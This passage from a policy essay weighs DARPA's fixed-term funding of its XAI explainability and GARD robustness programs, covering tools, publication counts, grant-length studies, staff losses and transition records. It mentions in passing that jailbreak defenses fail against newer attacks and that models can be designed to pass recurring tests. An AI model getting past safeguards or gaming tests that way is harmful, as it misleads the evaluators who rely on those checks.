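A rougher approach is to look at what people built without either program. SHAP, one of the best-known explanation tools, came from the University of Washington. It divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 50 percent chance of getting a loan. For one applicant, knowing only her income raises that to 60 percent, knowing only her debts lowers it to 30 percent, and knowing both makes it 45 percent. Income adds 10 points if it is counted before debts and 15 if it is counted after, so SHAP gives it the average, 12.5. Debts get minus 17.5 by the same method, and the two add up to the five-point drop.

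SHAP's developers published their paper in May 2017, the month work on XAI began, so XAI can't have produced it. Facebook released Captum, a collection of explanation methods for models built in PyTorch, in 2019. In robustness, academic researchers started RobustBench in 2020, a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under a shared set of attacks.

Without DARPA, the field would therefore probably still have had popular explanation software and a common robustness test, but it is less clear who would have paid for the more expensive experiments. SHAP and Captum calculate explanations but don't test them on people, whereas about 12,700 people took part in XAI's user studies. RobustBench mostly covers faint changes to images, while GARD also paid for tests with printed patches, sound and video.

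This comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs because it sets everything XAI produced against only the successful tools from elsewhere, such as SHAP. Dozens of explanation tools from other laboratories may have disappeared without anyone noticing.

### Did researchers publish less when the money stopped?

The available counts show no fall in the number of papers after XAI ended. If either field had depended heavily on DARPA, its output should have fallen after its program ended. The number of papers that matched Kim and colleagues' search for user studies of explanations more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), covers "responsible AI", a broader category that includes fairness and privacy. Leading AI conferences accepted 992 papers in this category in 2023 and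 1,278 in 2024, and the number had risen every year since 2019.

Explainability research could have declined without lowering these counts if fairness research, which is in the same category, grew quickly enough. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes continued growth in AI publications overall. Responsible AI papers increased by 28.8 percent in 2024, but if the total number of papers the conferences accepted grew at the same rate, the field's share did not change.

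XAI was also too small to have a clear effect on totals like these. If each of its eleven technical teams had published five papers a year and then stopped, the loss of 55 papers a year would be less than a fifth of the increase in responsible AI papers between 2023 and 2024.

The figures are even less useful for judging what happened after GARD. DARPA's last budget year for the program ended in September 2024, and researchers usually submit papers months before a conference accepts them, so the 2024 count mostly reflects work done before then. Kim and colleagues' count starts in 2021, so it can't be used for a comparison with the years when XAI was running.

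The counts are good evidence against a collapse in explainability research after 2021, but not against slower growth. They are also a poor measure of progress, because researchers could publish twice as many papers without producing explanations that help anyone. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI wrote that the standardized data needed to track progress on explainability does not exist.

### Long grants and tolerance of failure

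The best evidence on how funding terms affect research comes from biology. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked, and the NIH renewed his grant in 1984. He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed to get strong data in time.

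Capecchi took a risk despite his funder's rules. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether scientists take more such risks when the rules tolerate failure. It compared 73 life scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere to run their laboratories.

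| | Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant | XAI and GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years for most | Three to five years | About four years |
| Renewal | Usual at least once | Competitive | None |
| What the funder chooses | A person | A project | A team to work on DARPA's problem |
| Early failure | First review is lenient | Can end the funding | GARD set numerical targets for each phase |

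The institute was lenient. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments after the first term and 28.3 percent of the remaining ones after the second, and scientists' achievements affected renewal only at the second review. Scientists who lost their appointments got two more years of support while they looked for other funding.

Azoulay and colleagues removed 49 scientists who had no close match in the other group. They then weighted the prize winners so that their earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. A Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 97 percent.

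The Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This makes it harder to argue that the institute simply picked people who were about to succeed. The scientists also changed subjects more, judging by the keywords on their papers.

The two groups' output stayed close for three years after the appointments, and the Hughes scientists moved ahead only after four or five. An XAI team on the same schedule would have lost its funding just as the benefits began. The delay might be shorter in AI, because machine learning experiments usually take less time than breeding mice, but Oregon State's team still needed several studies to develop its review procedure.

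The study by Azoulay and colleagues is weaker evidence for longer terms than it first appears. Hughes scientists also got more money, more freedom and better feedback, and the researchers could not separate the effects of these from the effect of more time. Per dollar, Hughes scientists published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. DARPA might get some of the same benefit by letting teams change direction within a four-year program. The study also concerns exceptional scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues doubted that the scheme would be easy to expand.

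Citations are a particularly poor measure of success in robustness research. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2020 had all appeared at leading conferences. Researchers can keep citing a broken defense as an example of what goes wrong, so a highly cited paper may describe a defense that doesn't work.

DARPA's arrangement also creates different incentives from the other two. In Manso's theory, which the study draws on, researchers explore more when their funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. A program that never renews its teams removes the fear of losing a renewal, but it also removes the reward. GARD kept some of the pressure by setting targets for its first 12 months.

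### What happens to staff when a grant lapses

A grant's end affects people as well as projects. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses linked university payment and tax records to compare staff in labs whose funding was interrupted with staff in labs whose money arrived on time. It covers only NIH grants that came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018 and were eventually renewed. More than a fifth of these renewals arrived over 30 days late.

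| Group | Increase in the share with no US job |
|---|---|
| All staff in labs with one main NIH grant | 3 percentage points |
| Graduate students and postdocs in those labs | 6.1 percentage points |
| Faculty in those labs | No effect found |
| Staff in labs with several main NIH grants | No effect found |

The three-point increase put the rate about 40 percent above normal, and it lasted at least five years. About half of the people behind the increase had left the country, and most published less than before. Staff who kept working in the US earned 20 percent less than staff in labs with uninterrupted funding. Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that labs could not cover even a brief gap. One lab head said a technician had taken another job by the time the money came.

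Unlike the NIH labs, which got their money in the end, XAI teams had no renewal to wait for. But they knew the end date years in advance and could plan for it, while NIH lab heads did not know when or whether they would be paid. Machine learning graduates also had many well-paid alternatives in 2021, so a student who lost her XAI funding was unlikely to be out of work for long, though she might have taken a job unrelated to explainability.

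The finding about labs with several grants generalizes better. Goldstein and Balaji thanked six sponsors in one 2019 paper, so the end of GARD alone would not have left a lab like theirs without funding. A group that depended on one DARPA program would have been at much greater risk.

The study also gives a reason to distrust the reassuring parts of the record on the people who worked on XAI and GARD. The NIH delays had no measurable effect on the employment of professors, who are the easiest researchers to trace, but students and junior staff suffered most. If the end of XAI drove people away from the subject, students and junior staff would be the most likely to leave and also the hardest to trace.

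### How often DARPA's results reach users

Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine how military technology moves from research into use. In a November 2015 review, GAO reported that DARPA had had some success with this transition since 2010. But GAO could not calculate a reliable success rate for the 150 programs DARPA had completed in the previous five fiscal years, because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently.

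Whether GARD succeeded depends on whether it is judged as a program or by its software tools. As a program it succeeded, because the CDAO took over some of its work. But of the three tools Armory, ART and MART, only Armory went to a military office. ART stayed with IBM, and Intel stopped maintaining MART.

GAO examined a random sample of ten programs and found four factors that contributed to successful transitions. The most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area of sustained interest to DARPA. Both were usually apparent when a program began.

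These two factors fit the difference between XAI and GARD reasonably well. DARPA's call for XAI named no organization that would refine the software, and DARPA then waited five years before making explanation a main subject of its funding again. GARD gained a customer in the CDAO, and DARPA soon followed GARD with SABER. But the CDAO did not exist when GARD began, so the demand that helped most was partly luck. Ten programs are also too few to show that these factors caused the successes.

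The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, an older and more favorable assessment, called DARPA's record over forty years "excellent". It counted more than 120 products or technologies in fielded military systems, about three a year, rising to about five a year in the last decade it covered. It did not count attempts. At 150 programs in five years, or 30 a year, five products a year would be roughly one for every six programs, but the two figures come from different periods and one program can produce several products.

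The Pentagon also runs programs solely to move technology to military users. Those that GAO examined in an earlier review reported that, on average, over 70 percent of their projects had transitioned. About a quarter of the projects went to organizations such as test centers for further development, much as Armory went to JATIC. In another review, GAO found that half of 44 completed projects from the Rapid Innovation Program, one of these transition funds, had reached users. DARPA takes on earlier and riskier research, so a lower rate would not mean it was performing badly.

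A good transition rate would be weak evidence that anyone benefits, because a tool counts as a success when an office accepts it, even if no tester there ever opens it. For AI assurance, a better measure would be the number of faulty models the tool helped testers reject, but nobody has published that number for either program's software.

### Three arguments for fixed terms

Fixed terms make money available for new work. DARPA spent $18.8 million on XAI in fiscal 2019. If DARPA had kept spending at that rate from fiscal 2022 through 2026, the extension would have cost about $94 million, more than twice the reported budget of AI Forge. Nobody can trace which later programs used the money freed when XAI ended.

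Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what DARPA funded instead. The case for it is fairly strong in robustness. By 2023, Jain and colleagues saw little left to learn from image defenses that fail against a fully informed attacker, and SABER's tests of complete military systems addressed a problem GARD had only partly covered. In explainability, though, DARPA moved money away from user studies while it was still unclear when explanations help.

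Supporters of fixed terms also argue that deadlines force results. DARPA's way of working, known as the ARPA model, combines a deadline with an unusually powerful program manager, who designs the research, controls the money and can move it quickly. *Fund Organizations Not Projects*, a 2022 policy paper from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports that former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar considers this power a big part of why the model works.

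XAI and GARD support this argument only in part. XAI delivered a public toolkit at the end, and GARD released its main tools more than two years early. But the managers who designed the programs, Gunning and Siegelmann, left before the programs ended and were not there to answer for the final results. The Potomac Institute had already listed high turnover among managers as a feature of DARPA. A deadline also can't make a hard problem easier. DARPA has published no scores showing whether GARD's teams reached the program's targets.

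The third argument is that DARPA can safely leave because, if an idea is valuable, other researchers will use it and other sponsors will pay for it. The MIT group's work supports this. Its method for rewriting image generators became a way to edit language models without further help from XAI, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

The argument applies less well to shared standards. Hoffman's satisfaction scale was freely available, but few of the researchers in Kim and colleagues' review used it. A researcher can build a career on a new editing method but gains much less from asking study participants the same questions as everyone else, even though the field would benefit. Researchers therefore had good reason to adopt XAI's ideas but little reason to coordinate on its measures. A sponsor that stays can require them to use the same measures.

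### Three arguments against them

When a fixed-term program ends, its software may be left without a maintainer, which is the most familiar complaint about this kind of funding. This happened to MART, but other tools found sponsors or already had them.

A more serious complaint for AI assurance is that fixed terms scatter the people who run the tests. Unlike a new material, which stays as strong as it was when a laboratory measured it, a defense against attack can fail a year after passing every test because someone has invented a better attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this with recent jailbreak defenses in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes a similar weakness in commercial models. Several leading models earned good safety ratings under normal use, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

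XAI and GARD support this complaint less than its logic suggests. The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated XAI, is a permanent institution, and Two Six kept engineers working on Armory for the CDAO. Neither organization broke up when its program ended, but DARPA's arrangement for testing many teams' work under common rules did end. Evaluators can therefore still have their jobs and software but no funding to test whether a 2022 defense withstands a 2026 attack.

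Critics can also argue that DARPA locks in a program's research problem when it writes the call for proposals. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, after XAI had ended and while GARD was in its later stages. Both programs therefore began before most people knew which systems would need explaining and defending.

But a longer term alone would not have solved this. If DARPA had extended XAI to 2026 under its original call, the teams might have spent five more years on drones and image classifiers. Ending a program at least gives DARPA a chance to ask a new question. The grants' flexibility seems to have mattered more than their length, since Maryland's researchers moved to watermarks and jailbreaks while GARD was still funding them. The Hughes institute gives its scientists the same freedom by funding people instead of projects.

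The complaint about fixed-term funding is strongest for explainability, where five years passed between XAI and AI Forge. Judging by how quickly GARD got a successor, a fixed term works best when the agency starts planning the next program before the old one ends.

### Was upkeep ever DARPA's job?

Defenders of DARPA can argue that its job is to find out what is possible, and that others should maintain what it finds. DARPA's budget supports this argument, since XAI was funded with applied research money, which was not meant for keeping a tool in service. GAO also found that DARPA put its time and money into radical innovation and treated transition as a secondary priority. Managers had to arrange handovers themselves with little training. DARPA mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's transition programs because, it said, their requirements were hard to meet within a three- to five-year program.

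DARPA has described its duties more broadly, writing in an undated publication that its job is "not done until those technologies are making a difference" and that it plans for transition even before a program begins. This is a promise to find someone to take up each technology, but it doesn't commit DARPA to paying for the technology forever.

By that standard, XAI fell short at the start because its call for proposals included no plan for who would maintain the software. GARD did better, though it made its plans after the program had begun. It is fair to criticize DARPA for not having a plan, but not for leaving bugs unfixed in 2026.

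Covering the 2015 review, Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported GAO's explanation of the "valley of death", where new technology stalls between the laboratory and the user. Buyers want more mature technology than research offices are willing to pay for. A useful tool can therefore go unmaintained even when both sides do their jobs properly.

### Proposed remedies

GAO made three modest recommendations: that DARPA assess each program's transition strategy at existing reviews, train managers more thoroughly, and publish more technical data from completed programs. The Defense Department answered that DARPA's leaders already discussed transition throughout a program, that tailored training better suited managers' short tenures, and that it would not require DARPA to use particular public archives. GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

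A formal transition review in 2019, halfway through XAI, would at least have shown that the toolkit had no committed user. DARPA would then have had three years to look for one before the CDAO opened. The agency might not have found one, but the search would have cost very little.

A maintenance fund would deal with the software more directly. Kitware's one-year award for two toolkits was $2.2 million, about 3 percent of XAI's estimated cost of $73 million. That award probably paid for new features too, so repairs alone should cost less. At the same rate, ten years of funding would cost $22 million, nearly a third of XAI's total. The fund would have to choose which tools to keep and could easily spend years maintaining software that nobody runs. Supporting a tool only if a user asks for it and contributes some staff time would reduce that risk.

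DARPA could also copy the Hughes institute's two years of reduced support. Paying XAI's teams a quarter of the 2019 budget for two more years would have cost about $9.4 million. This could have kept xaitk-saliency funded until the CDAO's agreement began and given students time to finish their studies. The money would probably have to be in place before the old funding stopped, because Tham and colleagues found that even short gaps did lasting damage.

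IFP proposes that the government fund a range of independent research organizations instead of separate projects, partly because studies have found that federal funding decisions are risk-averse. In AI assurance, such an organization could employ permanent evaluators to attack old defenses with new methods each year and repeat user studies as models change. JATIC does part of this work by maintaining shared tools, but its purpose is to help military testers, not to check researchers' claims.

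The staff of a standing test organization might grow attached to tests that no longer matter, as could happen with APRICOT's fixed set of patches. Developers who know that the same tests will return each year can also design models to pass them. The organization would need outsiders to propose new attacks and a rule for retiring old tests. It would also compete for money with the new programs that fixed terms make possible.

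DARPA could find out which of these remedies works by building a comparison into its next program. When the program ends, the agency could identify all the teams that merit an extension and, if it can't afford to extend them all, choose among them by lottery. Five years later, it could compare the two groups' software, staff and results. With a few dozen teams, only large differences would be clear, but they would be better evidence about fixed terms than anything from XAI or GARD.
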